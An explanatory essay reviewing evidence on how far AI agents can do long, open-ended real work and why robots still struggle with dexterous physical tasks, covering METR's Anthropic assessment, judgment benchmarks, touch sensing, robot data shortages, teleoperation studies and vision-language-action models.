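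Critics replied that the index might be a poor starting point, that Anthropic might simply be far ahead of the other two companies, and that some of the tasks might have been impossible. Naam responds to each objection in an addendum. Impossible tasks shorten an 80% horizon much more than a 50% horizon. METR intends its tasks to be solvable, but a researcher may ask an agent for something nobody could do. Suppose 15% of requests are impossible. To succeed on 80% of all requests, an agent must then succeed on 94% of the possible ones. If the odds of success halve each time task length doubles, this cuts the 80% horizon by 75% but the 50% horizon by only about 30%.

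Human time may also mean different things in the two measurements. METR times professionals who are new to a project, while someone at OpenAI may be thinking of a colleague who knows the code. If that colleague works five times as fast as METR's testers, a 12-minute task at OpenAI would count as an hour on METR's scale, and the ratio would fall from 33 to about 7.

Measuring at 80% success also widens the gap. A METR-style curve that passes through 80% at 12 minutes and 46% at about three hours has a 50% horizon of a little over two hours, or 11 times its 80% horizon. In METR's data, the 50% horizon is four to six times the 80% horizon. At 50% success, the ratio for OpenAI would therefore be around 12 to 18. The company's curve is probably flatter because its work mixes jobs that agents usually complete, such as monitoring training runs, with others that they usually fail.

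A 33-fold gap is only a delay if it stays the same size. Closing it takes five doublings, or 18 months if horizons double every 3.6 months and about three years at the older seven-month pace. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing. Between June and October, OpenAI's 80% horizon lengthened far more slowly than the extrapolations predicted, and if that continued, real work would fall further behind.

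Four months is a short record, though, and OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled between March and October. Both findings could be right if agents are completing more of the hard jobs without becoming much more dependable on short ones. Dependability on short jobs matters more to an employer who wants to stop supervising the agents.

### Faster progress at Anthropic

Some of the best evidence that agents can do demanding real work comes from Anthropic, and most of it is secret. METR staff spent 11 weeks there between August and October, examining whether AI was speeding up the company's research. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, although Anthropic let it use its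 models for free.

The main measurement is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

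In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the unreleased models rule out a single jump at Claude Mythos with no lasting change in pace, but concedes that someone looking only at released models could see one.

For real work, the cause of the acceleration matters more than its size. The index consists of benchmarks, and Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of METR's evidence involves tasks with clear answers. But raising those scores took real research, which meant thinking of experiments, running them and interpreting the results. If METR is right that AI accounts for most of the speedup, agents were doing a large share of that work. Lorica adds that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

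Anthropic removed METR's reasons for crediting AI from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR writes that the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative." Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers. Even those who saw the evidence found that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

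Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgment, which carries some weight because, according to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial speedup. METR's companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), also finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research by mid-July.

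Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster researchers would have to be working to produce such a change. Cotra took no part in METR's assessment and did not see the redacted parts. Overall progress comes from both computing power and better algorithms. If only the algorithms sped up, they would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Finding better algorithms takes labor, L, and computing power for experiments, E. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally:

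A = L^(1/2) × E^(1/2)

A is the rate at which algorithms improve. If AI does not change E, L must grow four to nine times to make A two to three times larger, because L grows with the square of A. Faster research also uses up easy ideas sooner, which brings Cotra's estimate to about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of around twelvefold.

If agents really made research ten times faster, the work people still do for each result would have to fit into a tenth of the time the whole result used to take. That would mean either that judgment never took more than a tenth of a researcher's time, or that agents now do some of it or help people do it much faster.

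However, both numbers are uncertain, because Cotra's depends on an assumed formula and the staff's is an impression. They are also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's report, in which agents fail about half the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Anthropic's models might be much better, or its researchers might need only a few minutes to fix a failed attempt.

The C compiler and the ported computer game that Cotra cited early in 2026 are further evidence that agents can sustain a long project, at least in favorable conditions. Both are unusually easy to check. A programmer can compile thousands of existing programs and see whether they run correctly, and can compare a ported game with the original.

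Progress in games is similar evidence. Mantell and Stewart report that within six months, the best models went from struggling with the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning more than 90% of runs at its base difficulty. Winning requires a long series of dependent choices, which the models of early 2025 handled badly in *Pokémon Red*. Still, games have fixed rules and clear outcomes.

### Whether training on verifiable tasks improves judgment

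A compiler, a game and a mathematical proof are verifiable tasks, meaning a program can quickly check whether an attempt succeeded. Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt, so developers have used it most on these tasks. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones.

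Tests in METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, provide evidence of a gap. Newsroom America reports that models designed new evaluations of AI, none of which METR's researchers considered useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor welcomed the tests and was not surprised by the results.

The evaluation task mixes judgment with context, since METR's employees know what they have already tried and what they need next. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a benchmark from Anthropic's fellowship program, separates the two better because people and models assess the same written proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, which were for AI safety research. Experienced researchers rated them, discussed their disagreements and could revise their scores. The benchmark keeps only 92 pairs on which the researchers felt strongly confident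 about which proposal was better.

Other researchers would agree with the benchmark's answers an estimated 77% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. With 92 pairs, the margin of error on the model's score is about ten percentage points either way. Fable 5 was therefore clearly worse than the researchers and perhaps only slightly better than chance. Fable 5 is older than Fable 5.2, and the test covers one narrow field.

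None of these tests has run long enough to show whether the gap is growing. Naam's widening ratio is better evidence that it is, despite its short record. The gap can widen even while judgment improves, if verifiable work improves faster.

Some of the training may well carry over. An agent that has debugged thousands of programs has practiced doubting its first explanation and looking for another, which would also help in planning research. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) describes giving Fable 5.2 a deliberately vague request for something impressive to show readers. Mollick saw creativity and judgment in the result and rated it at about the level of a human expert. Mollick also thinks the model's remaining weaknesses are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors. This is one user's impression, but the task was clearly open-ended.

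Developers can also turn human judgment into a score by collecting many more comparisons like those in *TASTE* and rewarding a model for agreeing with them. That would be slow and expensive, because experienced people have to read every example, and less precise than checking code. If researchers agree with the chosen answers only 77% of the time, even on pairs selected for confidence, a model trained on such answers would learn some of the researchers' mistakes and fashions.

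However, training on verifiable tasks may teach models habits that hurt in open-ended work. Developers try to remove faulty tasks from their training sets, so a model seldom benefits from checking whether the task itself is wrong. GPT-6 Astra seems to have shown this habit when it explained its blank results without questioning the flawed experiment that produced them. That interpretation is speculative, and an inexperienced human researcher might have done the same.

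Economic incentives may also delay the automation of judgment. Ho found writing the article easier than rebuilding the website, but expected AI to master the writing about a year after the rebuilding. One reason was that nobody can score writing reliably. Another was that the US has about 1.7 million software engineering jobs with median pay of $133,000, compared with around 350,000 writing jobs at roughly $70,000. By that rough count, software engineers earn about nine times as much in total as writers, so AI companies have good reason to concentrate on code first. Writing would then be automated later even if it were no harder for AI to learn.

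## Why physical manipulation is hard

A small error of movement can ruin a physical job even when the plan is right. A mechanic may know which bolt to loosen and still strip its head. Roboticists agree that machines are bad at this kind of work but disagree about whether robots mainly lack a sense of touch, training data or good enough hands.

### Dexterity, walking and factory motion

Dexterity, the skill of handling varied objects, is hardest when the fingers of one hand have to turn an object, slide it or grip it differently without putting it down. People do this when they pick up a pen by the wrong end and turn it around to write.

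A machine can have some dexterity without fingers. Amazon's Vulcan, a robotic arm that picks and stows goods in warehouses, adjusts its grip for books, bottles and bags of Skittles. A welding robot on a car line has no dexterity in this sense, however precise it is, because it repeats the same weld on parts that always arrive in the same place. Vulcan's dexterity is still narrow. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) attributes the success of warehouse picking to simple tasks in stable surroundings that companies can design around the robot.

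Walking tolerates more error than manipulation. Rivière and Denain point out that a robot can be ten centimeters off course without harm when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. Walking is also easier to practice in simulation, where a robot can fall many times before anyone copies its policy to a real one. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026), this training solved much of the problem of walking on two legs once robots had springy electric motors that could survive a fall.

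Dancing well shows little about a robot's ability to handle objects, because a dancing robot touches only the floor and nothing has to end up in a particular place. Boston Dynamics' humanoid robot Atlas can breakdance, but it moves very slowly when it grasps car parts. Even walking is not fully solved. When Quanta Magazine asked two leading engineers of humanoid robots whether their machines could handle whatever stairs or doorways they encountered, both said no.

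Dexterity also differs from perception, although robots often need both at once. In *Software and Hardware for General Robots*, Jang describes a robot called Stretch that can pull clothes out of a dryer while a person steers it. Jang suspected that its camera could not see inside the drum, so the robot would have trouble telling whether any clothes were left, a problem that better fingers would not fix.

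### Driving one screw

Someone screwing a shelf into a flat-pack bookcase has to find the hole, pick one screw out of a pile and turn the screwdriver in their hand until it points the right way. Vision guides most of this. But the hand often hides the tip of the screwdriver as it reaches the screw, and from then on touch gives better information.

Next, the person has to push and turn at the same time. Too little pressure lets the tip jump out, and too much damages the screw or the wood. Engineers have known how to program this balance for more than 40 years. They make a robot arm behave as if it had a spring attached, soft in the direction of the push and stiff in the others, so that the pressure stays even. But Scott Kuindersma, formerly of Boston Dynamics, told Quanta Magazine that the classical method requires a lot of knowledge about the robot, the task and the surroundings. A robot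 that has just opened the box lacks the knowledge that a factory has when it drives the same screw into the same panel all day.

The handle may also start to slip. Nerve endings in the fingertips detect the faint vibrations of a sliding object, and people usually tighten their grip without thinking. If the screw goes in crooked, they feel it bind, back it out and start again. If they put the panel on backward, they need to notice the mistake and change the plan, which takes agency as well as dexterity.

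In February 2026, Rivière and Denain classed furniture assembly as early-stage research, and no robot was close to doing the whole task. In the best demonstration they found, a robot at UC Berkeley held planks in place while a person drove all the screws. The last plank had special handles, probably because the robot could not grip it otherwise.

A robot hand can fail at different stages in different tasks. In *Towards Human-level Dexterous Teleoperation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) used 50 demonstrations to train a five-fingered robot hand to fit a light bulb by itself. In 15 attempts, it picked up the bulb 13 times, turned it the right way 12 times, lined it up with the socket only eight times and screwed it in seven times. A similar policy for sweeping with a brush failed to pick up the thin handle more than half the time, but nearly always finished the job once it had a grip.

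Jang thought it was a mistake to divide such jobs into separate skills and solve them one at a time. Watching the video of himself opening a package of dates, he could not tell where one grasp ended and the next began. Google had needed two or three years to build a system that could pick up almost any object, and grasping was only one of the skills he had used. Robot developers now mostly train one network on whole tasks, which avoids drawing these boundaries but requires many examples of each task.

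### Whether robots need a sense of touch

Rodney Brooks, whose companies have built robots from the Roomba vacuum cleaner to factory arms, thinks the usual examples leave out the most important information, which is touch. In *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), he reports that the hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. Biologists have found 15 families of nerve cells involved in touch, which respond to pressure, stretching, vibration and other stimuli.

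Brooks describes two videos from the laboratory of Roland Johansson, who studies touch at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, she tries again with her fingertips anesthetized, though she can still feel forces in her muscles and the rest of her hand. She fails several times to pick up a match, fumbles to turn it around and takes four times as long.

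The rest of Brooks's argument concerns training data. Machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text after engineers had put each kind of data into a suitable form. Speech systems, for example, use methods that telephone engineers developed to preserve what a listener needs to hear. Nobody has an equivalent way to record touch, store it and play it back. When Brooks was writing, Figure and Tesla planned to train their humanoid robots on videos of people at work, which contain no touch data. He called it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to match people at manual work within decades.

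Brooks has a commercial interest here, since his current company sells wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investment. The woman in the match test did light the match, and her difficulty is weaker evidence about robots than about people. She had relied on her fingertips all her life and had no time to learn another method, whereas a robot can train without touch from the start.

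Shortly before Brooks's essay appeared, Benjie Holson, a roboticist who works with him, published a better test, a set of 15 challenges for humanoid robots such as using a key and spreading peanut butter. Holson expected the hardest to take a year or more. The company Physical Intelligence completed 11 of them within about three months, using cameras and no force sensors, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it in months*. When the robot spreads peanut butter, a camera on its wrist shows its rubber fingertips and the bread deforming, which lets the policy infer how hard the robot is pressing. Holson now says useful home robots are at least six years away, down from his earlier estimate of at least 15.

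Vision can therefore replace touch for more tasks than Brooks's argument suggests, though it does not yet do so well. Rivière and Denain put the robot's average success rate on the challenges at around 52%, and it took about five times as long as a person to use the key. Holson warned that the robot might fail with a different sock or under different lighting.

Robots may be slow because they lack a sense of touch. Pulkit Agrawal, who studies robot learning at MIT, compared the problem to pushing a chair with a car. A driver who goes slowly enough can control where the chair ends up by watching it, and the forces hardly matter. Forces do matter at normal human speed, because a heavy, stiff arm can crush something before a camera shows a problem. Carolina Parada, head of robotics at Google DeepMind, told Quanta Magazine that her team had been surprised by how much robots could do without sensing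 force, but that even an internet-sized collection of position data would probably not be enough.

Kota, Reardon and Colgate (2026), in *The Missing Touch*, tested the value of touch. Volunteers remotely steered a robot to press one of two neighboring buttons or roll a small peg without seeing it. A pad with 32 tiny inflatable dots reproduced on the volunteer's fingertip the pattern of contact on the robot's finger. The pad cut the average time by 46% for the buttons and 33% for the peg.

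The researchers then trained one policy on peg-rolling demonstrations recorded with the pad and another on demonstrations recorded without it. The first succeeded in 12 of 13 attempts, and the second in 12 of 19. This supports Brooks's claim that people without touch produce poor examples for robots to copy. However, the numbers are small, and touch should help most in tasks that people do blind.

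### The 100,000-year data gap

Recordings of robots at work are scarce, even those that leave out touch. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at UC Berkeley, estimated the shortage in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (*Science Robotics*, August 2025). By his estimate, a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the data used to train a large vision-language model, which handles both text and images.

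A rough calculation comes close to this figure. Suppose a model trains on 15 trillion tokens, or word fragments, which make up about 11 trillion words. Someone who read 240 words a minute without stopping would finish 126 million words a year, so the text would take about 87,000 years, and images would add to that.

Robots need video matched with the exact movements of their joints. The largest such collection Goldberg knew of held about one year of recordings, which many robots and operators had produced in less than a year. At one year of data per year, catching up would take 100,000 years. This estimate depends almost entirely on the rate staying the same.

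| How fast robot data accumulates | Time to reach 100,000 years of data |
|---|---|
| One year of data per year, as Goldberg assumed | 100,000 years |
| 5.5 years of data per year, the average at one robot company | 18,000 years |
| One year of data in the first year, then twice as much each year | 17 years |
| 10,000 robots recording day and night | 10 years |

The second row is based on Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded and which gathered 22 years of data in four years from package-sorting machines. Large technology companies could afford the faster rows. If an operator cost $20 an hour, 100,000 years of teleoperation would cost about $18 billion, plus the price of the robots. These companies already spend more than that on data centers each year.

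The variety of the data may be a bigger problem than the amount. Ambi's machines sorted over 100 million packages in those 22 years, and sorting another million would teach a robot little about using a screwdriver. Goldberg proposes combining learning with conventional engineering, putting robots to work on narrow jobs, and using the data they collect to extend them to similar ones. Holson also worries about variety, because each step toward new objects and surroundings seems to take about ten times as much data.

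It is also unclear whether robots need as much data as language models. Many robot policies start from a model already trained on text and images, so they don't have to learn from scratch what a teapot looks like. Rivière and Denain cite a large Toyota Research Institute comparison in which a policy with broad earlier training matched or beat specialist policies on nearly all tasks. Pooling recordings from many kinds of robots and jobs could spread the cost of that training.

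Simulation could supply far more practice than real robots can. Goldberg considers it unreliable for handling objects, because friction depends on microscopic details of a surface and an error of less than a millimeter can make a robot drop a glass. Li and colleagues partly overcame this problem by training a controller for a robot hand in about 62,000 parallel simulations. It then worked on a real hand without further training. During practice they randomly froze some finger joints, which kept the controller from depending on the simulator's exact physics. The method still needed a separate controller and about 50 minutes of recorded human movement for each object, so it is far from a general solution.

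Videos of people are plentiful (YouTube alone holds about 35,000 years of video, by Goldberg's figures), but precise three-dimensional finger movements are hard to recover from a flat picture, and video does not record force. Purpose-made recordings work better. *TouchBridge* (2026) recorded people doing four tasks themselves and converted the recordings into robot movements. Policies trained on 60 of these demonstrations per task succeeded 72.5% of the time, compared with 77.5% for policies trained on 60 teleoperated ones. The recordings were also much faster to collect. If this holds for harder tasks, companies could gather data without buying a robot for every person who demonstrates.

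### Strength, durability and cost of robot hands

Weak hands limit what robots can do, and more data would not fix that. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* (April 2025) reports figures for two well-known designs. NASA's Robonaut 2 hand could carry nine kilograms and the Shadow hand four, while an average man can lift at least 20 with each hand. Strength is hard to add because electric motors small enough to fit in a finger produce little turning force for their weight and waste more of their power as heat. The number of touch sensors also varies, with one robot hand advertised as having 17 and another 94.

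Durability may be a more serious obstacle than strength. Brooks wrote that nobody had made jointed fingers strong and long-lasting enough for industrial use. In 2021, the blog post *Robots Must Be Ephemeralized* reported that five-fingered hands began to wear out or break after a few hundred trials. A worker who drives a screw every 20 seconds drives 180 an hour, so such a hand might not last a morning on an assembly line.

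Newer hands are probably tougher, but no one has yet shown this in routine work. Tyler Habowski, whose company Kyber Labs makes robot hands, said that "literally zero" were doing such work, according to *These Robot Hands Can Literally Make You An Egg Scramble Breakfast*. He was presumably not counting simple grippers, which factories have used for decades.

A robot hand that wears out quickly also makes each hour of work more expensive. A $5,000 hand that lasts 1,000 hours, for example, would add $5 per hour, not counting the rest of the robot. Rivière and Denain list humanoid robots at prices from $13,500 to $130,000. Touch sensors would add to the cost, and Holson describes them as more expensive and more delicate than cameras.

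Many jobs don't need a humanlike hand. Two parallel fingers that open and close have been the standard robot gripper since the 1960s, and the notes to Goldberg's interview on The Investor's Podcast list why simpler grippers often outperform human-like hands as a topic. Companies have also changed their packaging so that suction cups can lift it more easily, redesigning work around machines as farms did with the tractor. This works less well for a mechanic, who has to deal with whatever engine a customer brings in.

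### The teleoperation test

Having a person steer a robot can help separate these causes. If the person can do a job through the robot, its body is good enough for that job and it only lacks a good enough controller. Russ Tedrake, a roboticist at MIT, told Quanta Magazine that today's hardware is "incredibly capable" when a human brain controls it, and that people who blame the hardware are making excuses. In an early example from Jang, a person steered a two-armed robot called the PR2 through tidying a room in 2008, so the body has been good enough for that job for 18 years.

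Failure is harder to interpret, because the operator may be struggling with the controls. Li and colleagues showed this with seven tasks that required turning objects within a robot hand. When the system only copied the operator's finger positions, people succeeded less than 6% of the time. The researchers then let the operator indicate where the fingertips and the object should go, while a controller they had trained in simulation worked out how the fingers should push. The average success rate on the same hand rose to 75%. With a screwdriver, successes rose from 1 in 15 attempts to 11 in 15.

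The operators controlling the robot hand remotely knew what to do with a screwdriver, but they could not control contact finely enough from a distance, and a trained policy could. Anyone who had tried only remote control might have concluded that the hand could not use a screwdriver.

Two other studies support this. In *NestDex* (2026), operators using ordinary teleoperation never succeeded in moving an object with tongs. With software assistance they succeeded, and a policy trained on their demonstrations could then do the task alone. *Learning Beyond What Humans Can Demonstrate* (2026) describes three tasks, including serving wine, at which skilled operators consistently failed. Software guardrails that blocked unsafe movements made successful demonstrations easier to collect and also improved the robot's performance when it worked without an operator.

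Even a successful trial shows only that the robot's body can do the job at some speed, however slow. In *Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation via Conservative Value Guided Assistance* (2026), people picked up a pen in all 40 attempts, both with their bare hands and through a robot, but it took seven seconds by hand and 31 through the robot. Short trials like these also reveal little about wear, since a robot hand that survives 15 attempts with a screwdriver might still break within a week.

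### People and policies on the same robot

When people can do a task by controlling a robot, researchers can have a policy attempt the same task and measure how far its control falls short of theirs. In *Teleopit* (2026), two policies used a humanoid robot to put a bottle in a box about as reliably as the human operator did. *RoboDyna* (2026) used harder simulated tasks, many involving moving objects such as a ball on a ramp. Twelve people with a background in robotics succeeded on about half, several times as often as the best policy.

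| Study | Task | Person steering | Policy alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Teleopit* | Putting a bottle in a box | 96% | 90% and 95% |
| Li and colleagues | Using a hammer | 67% | 73% |
| Li and colleagues | Sweeping with a brush | 73% | 40% |
| Li and colleagues | Fitting a light bulb | 87% | 47% |
| *RoboDyna* | Simulated tasks, many with moving objects | 50% | 14% |

The policies trained by Li and colleagues were given easier versions of the tasks, which left out the final steps of putting things back. They still did much worse than people on the brush and bulb tasks. The small difference on the hammer task means little because there were only 15 attempts at each task.

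The control problem therefore seems minor for simple picking and placing but large for tasks that require fine alignment or prediction. *RoboDyna* also found that people did worse when they had to steer the arms. When they could move the simulated objects directly, they succeeded 77% of the time. On tasks that required predicting a path, they succeeded 67% of the time with direct control and 27% through the arms. According to the study, the direct-control figures should not be compared with the policies' results, but they suggest that correctly predicting a ball's path helps little if the arm arrives too late.

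People may need to take over from a robot only briefly. In *TEAR* (2026), software switched control between a policy and a human operator during a pick-and-place task. The policy made most of the movements, and the combination succeeded 90% of the time, which was close to continuous teleoperation and better than the policy alone. However, successful attempts took longer than when either the policy or the operator was in control throughout.

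*SAPS* (2026) tested three ways of combining an operator's commands with a policy's. All three beat the policy alone in simulation and on a real robot, and on the real robot they also beat operators steering alone. The policies must have contributed something the operators lacked, so a person's success rate at the controls is not an upper limit on what the same robot could do with a better controller.

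## What robot learning has achieved

Robot companies are trying to build better controllers by training large neural networks on many tasks at once. The standard design is the vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and an instruction such as "fold the towel" and outputs robot movements. By late 2026, robots running these models could fold laundry in homes they had never entered and pack parts on a car production line. However, most of the reported success rates come from companies that sell the robots or software, and few of the tasks have become paid work.

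### How a vision-language-action model works

Developers start with a network trained on images and text from the web. In July 2023, Google introduced RT-2, which added robot commands to the output of such a network. *Can robotics take off like GenAI?* (Lambert, 2023) traces RT-2 back through almost five years of Google projects, which gradually added more tasks, more data and better language models.

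In imitation learning, a person teleoperates the robot through a task while software records the camera images and joint movements. Developers then adjust the network until it responds to similar images with similar movements. Holson told Scientific American that somebody has to demonstrate a task hundreds of times. But according to Rivière and Denain, Physical Intelligence collected under nine hours of recordings for most of the tasks in Holson's set.

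A policy trained only to imitate demonstrations can go wrong quickly once it departs from them. If the robot reaches a centimeter too far, the next camera image looks slightly different from anything in the demonstrations, so the next movement is likely to be worse. In the worst case, the total error grows with the square of the number of decisions.

Most models output a short chunk of movement, often about a second long, instead of one joint position at a time. A two-minute task at 50 positions a second has 6,000 positions but only 120 one-second chunks. But the robot reacts late if something moves mid-chunk. A large network also takes time to compute each chunk, which can make the robot pause or jerk. In June 2025, Physical Intelligence published a method for keeping movements fast and precise despite this delay.

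Physical Intelligence's π0.7 model, from April 2026, uses two networks. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, it builds on one of Google's open language models, which has four billion parameters. A smaller network with 860 million parameters, called the action expert, generates the movements.

Imitation alone rarely makes a robot faster or more reliable than the people who demonstrated the task, so developers use reinforcement learning on the robot's own attempts. When a two-minute attempt fails, it is hard to tell which movement caused the failure. Physical Intelligence's π*0.6, from November 2025, uses a second network to estimate how well an attempt is going, and training favors movements that improve the estimate. The company says the model can double the amount of work a robot gets through on tasks such as making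 espresso (The Robot Report, *Physical Intelligence raises $600M to advance robot foundation models*, 2025).

### From new homes to new robots

*Physical Intelligence's Vision-Language-Action Model, π₀.₅, Delivers a More Generalized Robot Brain* quotes the company as saying that generalization is a bigger challenge than agility or dexterity. Generalization means doing even a simple task correctly in a new place or with new objects. In a mechanic's work, though, generalization and dexterity are hard to separate, because every rusted bolt is a little different.

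Physical Intelligence tested its robot-control model π0.5 in April 2025 in homes that were not in its training data. A robot running the model put clothes in laundry baskets, put other items away and made beds. The model's training data came from about 104 homes, and it did nearly as well as a comparison model trained in the test homes. But Rivière and Denain note that it often failed on the first try.

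How well robots folded laundry depended heavily on the garment. Physical Intelligence reported 95% success on T-shirts and shorts but 75% on harder items such as jeans. Its robots took about five times as long as a person to fold a towel and about 20 times as long to fold an inside-out T-shirt. A later model, π0.6, folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home.

In February 2026, Physical Intelligence described how its models performed at other firms. A laundry robot from Weave Robotics ran without help 92% of the time at a commercial cleaner's, and another robot packaged 165 items an hour in a warehouse, according to RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026). The 92% is a share of running time, so it can't be compared directly with a success rate. At that rate, a person has to help for about 38 minutes of an eight-hour day.

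Longer tasks also require memory. A robot that sees only the current image may be unable to detect whether it has already added detergent. In March, Physical Intelligence gave its models short-term and long-term memory, which it says lets them perform complex tasks lasting more than ten minutes.

Physical Intelligence reported that with its π0.7 model, skills had begun to transfer between machines. According to the company's announcement, quoted in ForkLog's *Former Google Engineers Unveil AI for Robots with ‘Untrained’ Skills*, the model folded shirts with a new robot even though the developers had no recordings of that robot folding shirts. It also worked out how to use an appliance when a person coached it in words. The company's researchers describe the results as early signs that a robot model can recombine skills the way a language model recombines pieces of text. If they are right,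 a company that changes its hardware won't have to record every task again.

### Scaling laws and the "bitter lesson"

Developers of language models found that prediction errors fall along a smooth curve as data and computing power increase. These scaling laws let them estimate how good a larger model would be before paying to train it. In November 2025 the company Generalist presented its GEN-0 model as evidence that scaling laws also apply to robots, because more pretraining (the broad first round of training) improved the model's results after further training on particular tasks.

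Its successor, GEN-1, followed in April. Generalist says it "crosses into production-level success rates" on a broad range of physical skills, and Ars Technica covered the model in *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* (2026). A scaling law does not imply a 99% success rate, however, because performance can improve smoothly with more data and still level off before it is good enough to sell.

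Sunday, which makes a home robot called Memo, pretrained its ACT-2 model on sensor recordings of people. It described the model in *ACT-2 Preview* (2026), a company announcement rather than a research paper. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, discussed the announcement in *Import AI 466* in July 2026 and wrote that the "bitter lesson" works in robotics too. The phrase is Sutton's, and it refers to his argument that general methods using more computing power eventually beat methods built on human expertise.

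In its most informative experiment, Sunday varied the amount of pretraining, kept the later training the same, and tested each version on laundry in familiar and new surroundings. Each figure is based on 50 attempts.

| Share of the pretraining data used | Success in familiar surroundings | Success in new surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 14% |
| 12% | 100% | 90% |
| 25% | 100% | 92% |
| 50% | 100% | 96% |
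| All | 100% | 100% |

The first row shows that demonstrations can mislead. The robot succeeded 96% of the time in the company's own rooms but was nearly useless elsewhere. The rest of the table supports Clark's reading, since broad pretraining almost eliminated the difference between the two settings. But 50 attempts are too few to establish near-perfect reliability. A robot that fails 6% of the time has about a 1 in 22 chance of completing 50 attempts without a failure.

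Sunday also measured how success rose with the amount of pretraining data, but these results are less convincing. With an eighth, a quarter and half of the data, using the highest-quality recordings, the failure rate was 24%, 12% and 8%. With all the data it was 0.9%. The earlier doublings at most halved the failure rate, while the last cut it almost ninefold. The 0.9% is also the failure rate from Sunday's main test, so the full model may have received extra training that the smaller versions did not.

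Without that last point, each doubling of the data cut failures by a little under half. At that rate, going from 99% to 99.9% would take four doublings, or 16 times as much data. Three points are a weak basis for extrapolation, but they suggest that pretraining alone would be an expensive way to get there. Sunday uses a cheaper method. It repeatedly runs the robot in its own facilities and trains on the failures, relying on the pretrained model to carry the improvement into other homes.

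In the main test, ACT-2 folded 778 of 785 garments in unfamiliar homes with no home-specific preparation. The company fixed its scoring rules in advance, and two of its annotators checked each result. The score included nine types of clothing, among them T-shirts and trousers, but excluded socks and underwear. Blouses had the lowest success rate, with 18 successes in 19 attempts.

The average fold took 2 minutes and 19 seconds, so a load of 30 garments would take about 70 minutes. At a 99.1% success rate, the robot would finish about three-quarters of such loads without a failure. That is probably good enough for a household, because the owner can refold the occasional garment the robot gets wrong.

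Sunday also trained four copies of the model on one demonstration each of a new folding technique. All four could then use the technique on a garment they had not seen in that training. One demonstration is far fewer than Holson's hundreds, but a new way to fold a shirt differs little from the old one. Sunday says its model is learning to vacuum, fasten zippers and make coffee, but the company has not yet tested those skills to the same standard.

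### Gemini Robotics 2.5 at Mercedes-Benz

Google DeepMind covers more tasks with one model. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced the company's newest vision-language-action model on November 10. The company tested it on more than 200 tasks and reported success rates 30–100% higher than an earlier model's, depending on the type of task, and speeds 20–30% higher. A Chinese news report, 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), lists results for individual tasks.

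| Task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Serving pastries with tongs | 5% | 100% |
| Closing a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
| Taking down a hanging mug | 29% | 75% |
| Untying a ribbon bow | 0% | 70% |
| Hanging up a cardigan | 0% | 62% |
| Sweeping trash into a dustpan | 0% | 52% |
| Folding trousers | 0% | 40% |

The gains are large, but the starting scores need careful interpretation. In July, Google DeepMind reported 32% success on a dustpan task for the previous version, Gemini Robotics 2, according to Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, so the zero in the table must come from a different model, robot or version of the task.

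Sunday's ACT-2 folded 84 of 85 pairs of trousers, while Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 folded 40%. The robots and tests differed, but a likely reason for the gap is that Sunday concentrated on laundry while Google DeepMind spread its effort over hundreds of tasks. No company has yet shown high reliability on one task combined with broad competence.

The best-known result comes from Mercedes-Benz factories in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apptronik's humanoid robot, Apollo 2, picked metal brackets out of bins of loose parts and placed them in containers in the order the production line needed. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) describes the project as a proof of concept. Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands, and a second model kept track of the job. Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas,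 said that a few weeks of extra training improved the robot's performance considerably, and that performance dropped only slightly on the real line.

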